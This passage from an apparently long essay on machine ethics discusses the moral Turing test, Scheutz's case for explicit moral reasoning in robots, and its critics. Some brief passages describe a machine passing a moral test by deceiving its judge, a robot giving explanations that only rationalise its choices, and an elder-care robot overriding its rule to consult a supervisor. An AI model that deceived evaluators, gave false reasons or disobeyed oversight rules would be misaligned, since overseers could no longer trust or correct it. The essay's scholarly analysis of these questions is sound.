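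The moral Turing test has a similar weakness. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000, limits the conversation to morality. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that such a test rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving acceptable answers that rest on poor reasoning. A machine capable of better moral performance than people would have to hide this to pass. They recommend verification instead. Designers should make the machine's reasoning transparent and have it represent its norm-based decisions explicitly, so that people can check whether this reasoning reliably determines what the machine does.

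Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of the test with the language model GPT-4. The model failed, because people identified which moral evaluations came from the computer more often than chance would predict. But Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations because the reasoning seemed better than the humans'. They worry that people may uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from such models. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test as a sufficient condition only. On this view, passing is good evidence that a machine can act morally, but a failure like GPT-4's proves little. The test still does not help to separate explicit agents from implicit ones, because that depends on how a machine arrived at its answers and the judge sees only the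 answers.

The 2018 definition has this problem too. A language model could easily meet it, since people can often predict which options the model will treat as acceptable and no developer can guarantee every answer. The model would still meet it if its stated reasons had no influence on its choices. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues write that, in analysing harms, the causal chain behind a machine's behaviour matters rather than the rationalisations that follow, but their definition includes no test of that chain.

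An experimenter can learn something about a robot's reasoning without inspecting its model, by changing one detail of a case at a time. Suppose the robot lets its owner sleep and cites respect for her wishes. The experimenter can run the case again, this time with the owner having asked to be woken. If the robot still lets her sleep, and now explains that rest is good for her, her wishes probably did not decide the first case either. The experimenter can also change details that should make no difference, such as her name or the order of the options. If the robot's choice changes but its explanation does not, the explanation is a rationalisation.

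Experiments like this suggest how to apply Moor's test to a machine in which nobody can find a written principle. Moor allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical knowledge through training, so he cannot have required an explicit agent to contain a readable rule. It may be enough that something in the machine represents an ethical consideration, such as the owner's wishes, and that the machine's choice depends on it in the right way across many cases. A language model might meet this standard for questions about waking people and fail it for questions about reading their letters. Developers can also replace a principle in the model's instructions with another, as an engineer could with ETHAN's ranking, and see whether its choices change to match. But the checker could go through every combination of ETHAN's concerns, whereas a language model accepts far too many inputs for anyone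 to try them all.

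## Scheutz's argument that robots must reason about ethics

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz (2014) tries to show that built-in safeguards must eventually prove inadequate, which Moor did not show. An agent architecture is the design that connects a robot's sensing, decisions and movements. Scheutz argues that robots whose architecture includes neither explicit moral norms nor explicit moral reasoning "will inevitably inflict harm on humans". He thinks human-like moral competence could reduce this harm but not eliminate it, because some situations offer no harmless option.

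In numbered form, his argument is:

1. Robots that live among people work in an open world, so their designers cannot foresee every situation.
2. Any ordinary decision can become morally charged.
3. Implicit ethical agents are safe only in the situations their designers foresaw. Elsewhere they may do harm, and they neither notice it nor learn from it.
4. Patching their decision rules does not solve the problem.
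5. Keeping robots out of human society is unrealistic.
6. Therefore, only explicit moral reasoning can reduce the harm.

The first three premises imply that implicit agents will sometimes hurt people. The fourth and fifth rule out better rules and fewer robots as alternative remedies.

Scheutz developed the idea of moral competence with the psychologist Bertram Malle. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) divide it into four components: a system of norms and the language to discuss them, moral thought and emotion, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. A robot with all four could recognise that it is about to break a promise, decide whether to break it anyway, and explain its decision afterwards.

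### The cat, the doll and the warehouse

Scheutz describes three invented cases that he considers likely enough to happen. They involve a vacuum robot and a cat, a crying doll and a toddler, and a warehouse robot that stops short. One can fill in the details in various ways. For example, the vacuum robot might drive over a sleeping cat's tail. The doll might cry until someone picks it up, while a toddler who cannot reach it becomes more and more upset. The warehouse robot might brake hard because a worker is standing beside its path, and a second worker walking behind the robot might run into it.

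The vacuum robot cleans, the doll cries and the warehouse robot stops, all as their designers intended. The warehouse case is the most awkward for a defender of safeguards, because stopping is the robot's safeguard. A designer who assumes that a stationary robot is safe has overlooked the person behind it.

Scheutz also points out that robots of the time could not detect that an action they had chosen was a moral violation, and so could not learn to avoid it. The vacuum robot, for example, registered the cat's tail as a small bump at most. That was a fair description of those robots, but implicit agents could still learn to avoid some harms. An engineer could fit the vacuum robot with a microphone and train it to avoid whatever it was doing just before an animal cried out. It would then learn from hurting cats without having any principle about them. However, someone would first have to think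 of cries as a sign of harm, and the robot would learn nothing from an animal that suffers quietly.

### Open homes and ordinary decisions

Homes are good evidence for the first premise. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of AI models that control robots, contrasts homes with laboratories and factory floors. Homes have changing furniture layouts, misplaced objects, pets, children, sharp tools, hot surfaces and cleaning chemicals, and no designer could list every arrangement of these things.

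But designers don't need to foresee every arrangement if they can foresee the dangers. The vacuum robot's designers could easily have known that many of their customers have cats, even though they could not have known about this particular cat on this carpet. The case therefore looks more like an oversight than something unforeseeable. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosopher Alejandro Rosas holds that designers can always make a robot ethical without an explicit reasoning program if it works in a limited domain. He thinks healthcare robots work in such domains. Scheutz's premise is most plausible for robots that do many tasks and move freely around the house.

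The second premise depends on an argument that Scheutz and Malle also give in *Think and Do the Right Thing*. Any decision that involves several agents becomes morally charged if the consequences of the available actions change so that one action harms some people and spares others, while another does the reverse. This can happen even though the actions themselves stay the same. For example, carrying a tray across a room is an ordinary task, but it becomes morally charged if somebody faints in the doorway.

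Later work on robot safety has turned this observation into a method. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts with questions about whether something is safe, together with their answers, and uses a language model to add one statement to the situation that would reverse the answer. This makes the questions harder and less obvious. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies household commands that are harmless in themselves but become hazardous because of some small feature of the surroundings, such as "Heat up the soup" when there is a metal spoon in the bowl.

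This shows that ordinary decisions can become morally charged, but not how often they do. Almost any decision could also lead to a medical emergency, yet shop assistants don't need medical degrees. The premise supports requiring robots to reason morally only if morally charged situations are common enough, or bad enough, to justify the effort. Scheutz and Malle think such situations are very likely because human obligations conflict. They describe human norms as a partly inconsistent network of obligations with different priorities and strengths. A robot that joins a household takes on some of these obligations, including some unintended conflicts between them.

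### Patching the decision rule

Many robots choose by expected utility. For each available action *a*, the robot multiplies the probability of success, *p*(*a*), by the value of success, *v*(*a*), and subtracts the cost, *c*(*a*):

EU(*a*) = *p*(*a*) · *v*(*a*) − *c*(*a*)

The robot then takes the action with the highest result. The values and costs usually concern the robot's task, such as clean carpet, time and battery charge. If nobody has entered a cost for hurting a cat, a route over its tail scores as well as any other route of the same length. Scheutz considers several repairs to this kind of rule and finds a fault in each.

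The simplest fix is to give the robot a list of forbidden actions. Before it calculates anything, the robot removes the forbidden actions *F* from its available actions *A*, then chooses from the remaining set, *A* ∖ *F*. The list can vary with the situation, as Scheutz allows, since pushing someone is wrong in a corridor but right when a shelf is about to fall on him. But because doing nothing is not on the list, the robot may still do nothing while someone comes to harm.

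Designers can therefore treat inaction as another action and forbid it where it would be harmful. But this rule only requires the robot to do something and doesn't specify what. If someone has collapsed, the robot could comply by going back to vacuuming instead of helping.

If the designers next tell the robot to choose the best permitted action, it will still rank actions by the same formula, so "best" will mean best for the task. When fetching a blanket and calling an ambulance are both permitted, the robot will fetch the blanket if that uses less battery. The instruction also fails when every action is forbidden. If moving an injured man would hurt him and leaving him where he is would also hurt him, then *A* ∖ *F* is empty, and the robot cannot identify the least bad action because a plain list does not rank the forbidden ones.

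The last repair is to give up strict prohibitions and put moral values into the utility function, so that the robot can compare all its options on one scale. Scheutz objects with the example of a robot that finds a wounded person and can either carry the person or call for help. In an illustration with invented numbers, carrying is worth 10 and calling is worth 7, both actions are certain to succeed, and calling uses no energy.

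| | Value | Energy cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call for help | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Carry, on easy ground | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Carry, on rough ground | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The robot carries the person on easy ground but calls for help on rough ground, even though the person's wounds and needs are the same in both cases. Its decision depends on its electricity consumption, which seems to be the wrong sort of reason.

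Whether it is the wrong sort depends on what the energy cost represents. If it represents the owner's electricity bill, the reversal is indefensible. But if carrying someone over rough ground might drain the battery partway there and leave the person stranded, the robot is right to call for help. In that case the designers should have included the danger in the probability of arriving. If that probability is 0.6, carrying is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 even before any energy cost, which is less than 7. The example shows that designers cannot rely on simply adding moral values to a formula that already contains other costs, but it does not show that every utility function will fail.

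Designers could also rank the considerations, so that energy matters only when two options are morally equal. Scheutz cites an essay by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin on rights as "trumps", which suggests a similar ranking. Such a right overrides ordinary considerations of benefit instead of being weighed against them. ETHAN already ranks its ethical concerns this way.

This makes the fourth premise less helpful to Scheutz than it seems. The early patches, such as the list of forbidden actions, are safeguards, but the utility function with moral values is a simple form of moral reasoning. A robot that stores such values and uses them to compare its options already has a good claim to be an explicit ethical agent under Moor's test. If the utility function fails, one kind of explicit agent fails, and Scheutz has to show that a better kind would succeed.

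### The elder-care robot

Scheutz's main dilemma concerns a robot, which Scheutz and Malle call Rob, that looks after a largely immobile person at home. Rob prepares food, feeds the person, makes sure they take their prescribed medicine, and alerts a remote supervisor if their health gets worse. It is obliged to keep the person's pain as low as possible and to consult the supervisor before giving any medication.

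One morning, after a very bad night, the person is in excruciating pain. Rob recognises this from the person's face and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed, but the person asks for pain medication instead. Rob knows that the medication is appropriate and has no side effects in this case, but still tries to contact the supervisor. Repeated attempts fail, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. Rob can either give the medication without permission or withhold it and let the person suffer needlessly.

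Scheutz and Malle also express the dilemma in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Let O*x* mean that *x* is obligatory and *m* stand for giving the medication.

- If Rob has no permission, then O¬*m*. Rob must not give the medication.
- If the person is in pain, then O*m*. Rob must give it.
- Rob has no permission, and the person is in pain.
- So O¬*m* and O*m* both hold, and Rob cannot do both.

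Someone can have two obligations that she cannot meet together, so this is not yet a logical contradiction. It becomes one if we add the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". If Rob ought to do each of two things, a standard rule of deontic logic implies that it ought to do both. By Kant's principle, Rob must then be able to do both, but it is not. We must therefore reject at least one of the obligations, but the contradiction does not determine which.

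Scheutz and Malle suggest that Rob could use Kant's principle to resolve the dilemma. Rob ought to get permission only if it can, and it cannot, so it may drop that obligation. They say it may then also drop the rule against giving medication without permission, and should record its reasoning so it can justify its actions to the supervisor later.

The first step works, but the second does not follow. Rob cannot obtain permission, but it can still obey the rule against medicating without permission by leaving the medication in the cupboard. Kant's principle therefore gives Rob no reason to drop that rule. Similarly, someone whose driving licence has expired may not drive just because the licensing office is closed. Rob may still be right to relieve the pain, but the reason would have to be that severe suffering outweighs the purpose of the rule in this case. That depends on how much each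 obligation matters, which the logic does not determine.

A human carer would have to make this judgment too. Scheutz and Malle think her decision would depend on how severe the pain is, how much empathy she has, whether she is willing to ignore strict orders, and whether she could justify herself to the supervisor afterwards. Most people would probably want her to give the painkiller. But the story stipulates that Rob *knows* the medication is harmless. In real life, carers need the supervisor's approval partly because they may be wrong about this. Suppose a night nurse gave the person a dose at five o'clock and did not write it down. A robot that reasoned that it should break the rule might then give an overdose, though obeying the rule would still leave the person in pain.

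Scheutz and Malle's second derivation concerns orders. In it, a robot must not harm anyone, but must also obey a person who orders it to do something that necessarily causes harm. They apply the widely accepted principle that if doing *A* necessarily brings about *B*, then an obligation to do *A* implies an obligation to bring about *B*. The robot is therefore obliged both to cause harm and not to cause it.

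This principle has strange results when *B* is a side effect. A nurse who ought to give a child an injection would also have an obligation to hurt the child, since the needle hurts. It is more natural to say that she ought to give the injection in spite of the pain. Scheutz and Malle want robots to distinguish between intended harm and harm that is an unavoidable by-product of a legitimate action. A robot that reasoned with their principle alone could not make that distinction. Even so, the example supports their more general point that explicit representations of obligations are not enough, because a robot can reason correctly with them and still find no action it can take.

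### From failed safeguards to better reasoning

Scheutz's argument works by elimination. Even if safeguards fail in unforeseen situations, patches do not repair them, and robots are here to stay, the argument still needs the premise that explicit moral reasoning would succeed at least sometimes where the alternatives fail. *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents* attributes this premise partly to Scheutz. On its account, an implicit agent might encounter situations that its designers did not anticipate, and an explicit agent "could address such situations" by reasoning from ethical principles.

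The vacuum robot is a good test. Scheutz sets aside the problem of perceiving that a situation is morally charged, but this is most of what went wrong with the cat. To spare the cat by reasoning, the robot would have had to know roughly the following:

- There is something on the carpet ahead.
- It is part of an animal and not a cable or the edge of a rug.
- Driving over it would hurt the animal.
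- The animal is asleep, or too old or slow to get out of the way in time.
- Hurting an animal is wrong unless there is a good reason for it.
- The robot could go round, or clean this part of the carpet later.

Only the fifth item is a moral principle. Without the second, the robot would mistake the tail for a cable and drive over it, whatever its moral principles. With the second and third, a simple safeguard such as "stop for animals" would be enough, so moral reasoning would not change the outcome for the cat in either case.

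Moral reasoning has an advantage when a robot knows the relevant facts but no designer connected them to a rule. Suppose a robot can recognise many kinds of animal, but its designers wrote a rule only for cats and dogs. If a tortoise is asleep on the carpet, a robot with only that rule drives on, whereas a robot with the principle that hurting animals is wrong goes round it. Similarly, if the warehouse robot knows that someone is walking close behind and that people run into things that stop suddenly, a general principle against causing injury could lead it to slow down gradually instead of braking sharply. Scheutz's argument is therefore strong for unforeseen combinations of facts that the robot can recognise, but weak for facts that it misses.

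*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) has since tested some of this in vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. It based its tests on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model had to choose the most likely injury from four options, then judge what would happen if a robot told the grandmother. Given the scenarios as text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. When short videos replaced the text, accuracy dropped by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, and by less for Gemini.

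These models evidently had plenty of common-sense knowledge about injuries, which Moor had feared computers would lack. They could apply it better to a description than to a scene. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but other results from 2026 are similar. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tested how well models recognise household hazards. From images alone, the best closed model detected 52.5% of them on average, and the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, detected 39.5%. Adding descriptions of the scene helped with most kinds of hazard, but a robot in a home would have to produce those descriptions itself.

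Scheutz's warehouse robot also has a modern counterpart. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a "proximity-collision fallacy", in which a model treats a person's closeness as evidence of a collision even when the person is standing still or outside the robot's path. The model does not account for which way the robot is moving or whether the distance is shrinking. If such a model controlled the brakes, the robot would often stop unnecessarily, however carefully it reasoned about the duty not to injure people.

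Some of the evidence favours Scheutz. Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models could follow stated physical limits, such as a maximum weight for each arm, when pointing to objects in a picture. All the models did better when given more computation to reason step by step before answering. Reasoning can therefore reduce violations when a model has both the rule and the picture, although the models were given these rules, which concerned lifting and gripping. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that tests with a benchmark called AgentSafe found that agents can notice a hazard and still fail to make a safe plan. Better reasoning could help with these failures, which are not due to perception.

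But a robot that weighs harms has to predict the effects of its actions, and the models in Jindal and colleagues' study were worse at this than at naming dangers. The best scores were 74% for judging how a proposed action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the remaining danger would be. With this error rate, a robot's reasoning would sometimes lead it to choose the more harmful option. There is even less evidence that such models can forecast danger while a robot is operating. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) calls the support for using them to predict failures limited, and found that the models it evaluated differed substantially in suitability.

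Scheutz also discusses a dilemma involving a self-driving car, and notes that a robot driver, unlike a human one, does not have to consider its own destruction. This is a reason to expect a robot that reasons about ethics to be less selfish than a person, but not to expect it to do better than a robot with good brakes and no ethical reasoning, since neither has to protect itself.

### Nine open questions

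Scheutz does not claim that anyone knows how to build the robots he asks for. He says it is unclear what human moral competence consists of, and so what a machine would need in order to have it. But more and more complex robots are entering society, and he argues that researchers cannot wait for psychologists and philosophers to agree. He offers a first list of questions for them to work on in the meantime:

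1. How can a robot detect a morally charged situation or a dilemma?
2. How can it detect that a set of actions is not permissible?
3. How should it represent moral matters, and use these representations in reasoning?
4. How can it detect that every possible action is impermissible?
5. How should it choose the best of several impermissible actions?
6. How can it include moral values in calculations of utility?
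7. How can it cope with the amount of computation and knowledge that an informed moral decision requires?
8. How can it reach an ethically sound decision within a time limit?
9. How can researchers find out whether people will accept moral robots?

The first is the question about the cat, and Scheutz's conclusion depends on someone finding a good answer to it. The fourth, fifth and sixth are the same problems that the patches failed to solve, and explicit agents have not solved them either. Scheutz may be right that only a robot that represents norms could ever solve them, but until one does, these failures count against both kinds of robot.

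The seventh and eighth questions are partly about hardware. Jindal and colleagues note that a robot needs fast models that run continuously on the device, and they found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower on safety than large ones. Extra reasoning helps, but it takes time, and a robot about to drive over an animal's tail has very little time to react. On the ninth question, Scheutz's laboratory had already found that people accept a robot's disobedience when it serves the team's goal, as long as the robot justifies it.

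### The 2017 article

Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, puts more weight on norms. He describes morality as present at every level of society, from basic etiquette and the expectations of social groups to the law. Robots in human settings will have to meet these expectations or risk causing harm. On this version of the argument, a robot can do harm without facing a dilemma or even an unusual situation. It might, for example, break an everyday norm by repeating a private conversation to a visitor. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, later extended the argument to whole communities, claiming that no human community can exist without norms and that communities of people and machines will not succeed without them either.

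This makes moral competence relevant to far more of what a social robot does, but it ties harm closely to breaking norms, and one can occur without the other. The crying doll upsets the toddler even though it breaks no obvious norm, since people expect such dolls to cry.

Scheutz also wrote in 2017 that no cognitive architecture had "even rudimentary moral or ethical competence", by which he meant the ability to judge situations by norms and values and to make sound decisions. A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, including perception, memory, planning and action, so the claim did not cover programs that only give ethical advice. Even with that limit, it set a high standard for "rudimentary", because Scheutz, Malle and Briggs had already presented a first attempt at a system to anticipate norm violations and justify those it could not prevent, in *Towards Morally Sensitive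 Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (2015). Scheutz and Malle were more measured in *Moral Robots* (2017), writing that research on such mechanisms "has just begun".

The claim is now out of date. Language models can judge many situations by common norms when given a description, and engineers connect such models to robots. They do not have all four components of moral competence to a human standard, but it is fair to say they have rudimentary competence. The harder problem in 2026 is turning what the robot's cameras and microphones pick up into a correct description of who might be hurt, a problem Scheutz set aside in 2014.

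Scheutz concluded in 2017 that all cognitive systems intended for human social settings urgently need moral competence. This demand is sweeping, given how much the three original machines differ. The warehouse robot might well benefit from reasoning about who is behind it, but the doll's makers could help the toddler more by having the crying stop by itself after a minute than by giving the doll moral competence.

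## Would safer design do instead of moral reasoning?

A timer that stops the doll crying is ordinary product design, and some critics of machine ethics think ordinary design is enough for every robot. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine and reject six reasons researchers have given for building robots that reason morally. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have this ability. Scheutz is one of their main targets, and they quote his claim that building morally competent robots is "the only way to minimize human harm".

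Formosa and Ryan wrote *Making Moral Machines* mainly to reply to the critics. Eight machine ethicists and commentators also replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, mostly in separate contributions, and some of them partly agree with the critics.

### Guards and limits on use

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where anyone may use them. Lawnmowers have blade guards, lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem.

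The safer-design objection weakens Scheutz's argument more than its proponents claim. He holds that an implicit agent is safe only in the situations its designers foresaw. That is true of a rule such as "stop for cats", but not of every safeguard. If a robot's arm is too weak to bruise anyone, it will not do so even in unforeseen situations, and the robot does not have to recognise those situations. A light vacuum robot with soft edges could drive over a cat's tail and do little more than wake the cat. Scheutz argues by elimination, but he rules out only changes to the robot's decision rule, not changes to its body.

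However, an arm that weak cannot help anyone up after a fall. Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of cases where safe design is not enough. A robot that only avoids pushing people into a river will not pull them out. A robotic triage nurse has to decide whose safety comes first when there is too little medicine for everyone. And a robot that always makes sure a patient takes her medicine ignores her right to refuse it. They think robots need moral reasoning in such cases if leaving the judgment to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

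Ordinary design can handle many rescues. A fall alarm, for example, calls for help without reasoning about anyone's duties. Most machines rarely face choices between lives, and many of Formosa and Ryan's examples of such choices involve self-driving cars that are about to crash. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the *Journal of Ethics*, calls relying on such extreme cases a "grievous error" and argues that there is little need to teach machines ethics. But patients refuse medicine every day, and guards and sensors can't determine whether a robot should keep asking them to take it.

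One of the critics' own examples also shows a safeguard going wrong. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's built-in breathalyser stops it from starting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with a fixed rule cannot consider that question, and ask whether this is better. The case supports Scheutz's view that safeguards fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, although an override button that also alerts the police might be a better remedy than a car that reasons about ethics.

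Safeguards and moral reasoning can also work together. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, describes a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, for the sake of her independence, but takes back control if she is about to hit something. In his scheme, the safeguard always overrides the ethical decision. The Andersons' contribution to the same collection contains a counterexample. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a speeding car, but a safeguard against pushing children would prevent this if it always took priority.

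### A moral situation and a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people and could hurt one of them. Its trainers make sure it is reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, software that analyzes a caller's breathing and speech during an emergency call to estimate how likely a heart attack is. A life may be at stake, but the human operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

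This objection is compatible with Scheutz's premise that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. It is a good objection to the inference that a robot in such a situation must reason morally.

Fabio Fossa replies that the task determines whether an autonomous machine has a moral role, so people do not choose this separately. If a person needs moral judgment to do a task, fully automating it gives the machine a moral role. Corti does not contradict this, because it only supports emergency operators, but software that replaced them would take over their moral role. Designers could make a machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but Fossa points out that it would then no longer be autonomous and fewer people would want it. Freezing can also do harm, for example if Scheutz's elder-care robot froze while its patient was in pain.

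Rosas thinks Corti needs more reliable knowledge of the facts, not ethics. Once it could recognise heart attacks as well as a person can, it could send the ambulance itself under a fixed rule. But if ambulances are scarce, a false alarm may delay one for somebody else, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed heart attack. A health authority could decide that in advance and give Corti a threshold, but nobody could do the same for every judgment a carer makes in a day.

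A robot can also end up in a role that nobody gave it. If someone faints in front of a robot carrying a tray, and no one else is at home, only the robot can help. Unlike a dog, which we would excuse for doing nothing, the robot could phone for an ambulance.

### Kettles, phones and factory robots

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also try to show that Scheutz's position leads to absurd conclusions. Scheutz does not define harm, and if it includes the misuse of personal data, many devices can cause it. A criminal could use data from a connected home to stalk or blackmail its owner, and a bank might use it to refuse her a mortgage. They argue that, by Scheutz's logic, every phone, fridge, alarm clock and kettle would need moral reasoning, and so would industrial robots.

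Scheutz's premise applies to situations in which an autonomous agent has to make a decision, and a kettle makes none. His 2017 conclusion covers only cognitive systems meant for human social settings, which excludes a welding robot behind a fence. Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster only needs to be safe. They defend the more modest claim that some machines that could harm people should reason morally.

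The phone is a harder case because an assistant that reads and answers its owner's messages makes decisions, some of which could hurt people. But it is not absurd to want such an assistant to take ethics into account. Ben Byford adds that connected devices could share ethical software on a central hub, so the kettle would not need its own.

The critics are right that the mere possibility of harm is a poor test of which machines need moral reasoning. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, offer a better one, which they call moral complexity. A machine faces moral complexity if two conditions hold:

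- Human ethicists cannot formulate a general and fully specific principle for what it should do.
- It can meet such an open-ended range of morally different situations that nobody could list them in advance.

An automated factory may be complicated without being morally complex. If the only moral concern is that the machines stop when someone walks in, detecting the person may be difficult, but deciding what to do next is not. Moral complexity can arise when duties compete, when the machine has to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real danger, or when it is hard to tell which features of a situation matter morally.

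### What "moral" adds to "safe"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if machine ethicists only want to stop robots from hurting people, they should call their machines "safe robots". Ethics is also about rights, freedoms and what makes a life good. Calling a robot moral encourages people to believe that it cares about them, which may help to sell it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins borrow a phrase from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who called the word "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in, unnoticed, human concepts that are no part of how a computer works.

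None of Scheutz's premises depends on the word. The objection has some force against the way he states his goal, because his 2014 argument is mostly about reducing harm. But a robot can be safe without acting well. Fossa imagines a patient whose illness has left her very weak but hasn't affected her judgment, and who decides to stop eating. Her care robot keeps feeding her and never injures her. The robot is safe, but many people would think it wrongs her.

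Erica Neely denies that calling a machine moral implies that it has feelings, since utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics do not specifically require an agent to feel anything. This is a fair point about how philosophers use the word, but most people who buy robots do not know these theories and may think the word does imply feelings. Even so, a new label would not do much to prevent misplaced trust, because a robot with a friendly face that asks its owner how she slept will seem to care about her whatever it is called.

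The *Responses* contain conflicting views on whether robots should give this impression. The Andersons think it is wrong to deliberately fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Rosas would let care robots mimic feelings, as long as they really follow ethical principles. Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour has much to do with trust. He thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her robot "what would you do if I fell down?", and that she may come to trust it if it consistently behaves as she expects.

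### Restricting the context

Some machine ethicists argue that robots need moral competence because they are becoming too complex for engineers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where such machines operate. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this causes no moral problem because the program can only play the board game Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment", as Formosa and Ryan describe. A dishwasher cleans dishes inside a box, so it cannot accidentally hit anyone, as a humanoid robot at the sink might. To envelop an AI system, people have to know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

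The proposal to use safer design instead of moral reasoning challenges two of Scheutz's premises: that robots must work in an open world and that keeping them away from people is unrealistic. Whether it succeeds depends on the robot.

Suppose a hospital robot carries clean linen to the wards. Engineers can map its corridors, limit its speed, teach the staff how it behaves, and program it to move to the wall and wait in any emergency. The robot then doesn't need to weigh anyone's interests. Poulsen generally favours explicit ethical agents in care, but makes an exception for surgical robots because an ethical decision that interrupted an operation could injure the patient.

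But fixed rules may not be enough even for a single task, such as triage or feeding. Designers could make a feeding robot stop whenever the patient refuses food. That would be right for Fossa's patient, but a delirious patient may also refuse, and it could be wrong to let her go hungry. In a hospital, the robot can call a nurse to judge which kind of refusal it is, so the restriction works because the staff do the moral reasoning.

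An owner can partly envelop a vacuum robot by shutting the cat in another room. She cannot do this with a robot that looks after her, because it has to work in every part of her domestic life, including her visitors, quarrels, illnesses and the bathroom. If she falls and asks the robot not to tell her daughter, her privacy conflicts with the reasons for reporting the fall. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield modelled a robot that keeps people out of danger by ranking first individuals and then outcomes. They warned that such rankings would be too simple for many situations, especially in homes, where privacy and reporting compete.

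Designers could restrict what the robot does instead of where it works, and have it refer every difficult decision to a person. Scheutz's elder-care robot already has such a restriction, and its dilemma arises because it cannot reach its supervisor. A backup phone line would solve that particular problem and is much easier to build than a robot with good judgment. But somebody would have to answer the calls, and Poulsen and the Andersons both want care robots partly because there are too few human carers. A robot that constantly needed a human's advice would therefore lose much of its value.

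Rosas thinks implicit rules are enough for today's healthcare robots, but allows a possible exception that matters for companion robots. A robot that has to make a patient feel cared for, in a sense related to love and friendship, may have to find a reasonable compromise between her treatment and her feelings. This might require moral reasoning even in a limited domain.

### Keeping responsibility with people

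If a robot reasons about what to do, people may start to treat it as responsible for the result. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued in 2008 that designers should keep responsibility "tethered to humans". In the same year, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should keep robots in their service and not design them to be moral agents. She assumed that people will own robots and so be responsible for what the robots can do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise both arguments. They also cite Amanda Sharkey, another critic of the word "ethical", who wants researchers to aim for safe machines instead.

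Formosa and Ryan separate three worries about responsibility. People may blame a robot when they should blame its developer or owner, and some evidence suggests that they do treat robots as responsible. Perhaps nobody is fully to blame. It is also unclear how anyone could punish a robot. Formosa and Ryan regard these as practical problems that regulation and convention can solve. A dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it, and the law could similarly hold a robot's maker or owner to account. One proposal for self-driving cars would have all users pay a tax or insurance premium to cover injuries. Formosa and Ryan concede that this leaves a "retribution gap", because some people want to see a particular person punished.

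A robot with only safeguards can also injure someone in a way nobody foresaw, so explicit agents are not the only robots that create gaps in responsibility. An explicit agent might make responsibility easier to trace. If it records its reasoning, as Scheutz and Malle recommend, an investigator can find out whether it had a bad principle or a faulty sensor, and who supplied that principle or sensor. The objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer robots that cannot reason about ethics, though it is a good reason never to accept "the robot decided" as an excuse from a manufacturer.

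Cave and colleagues describe a more gradual way for people to lose responsibility, which is an objection to explicit agents in particular. They start from the "automation paradox", in which automatic systems hide incompetence by correcting people's mistakes, and erode competent people's skills through lack of practice. The systems then tend to fail in unusual or difficult situations, when a person has to take over. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Nurses could similarly come to rely on a robot to decide when to press a patient to take her medicine, and then have to take over at short notice in the cases too hard for the robot. A robot with only safeguards leaves more of these decisions to the nurses, so they stay in practice.

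### One changed line of code

A robot that can work out what is good for a person can also work out what is bad for her. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used a small experiment to show how easily the first ability can be turned into the second. They imagined a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory, two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall played the woman and her assistant. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, and only the assistant knew which was correct.

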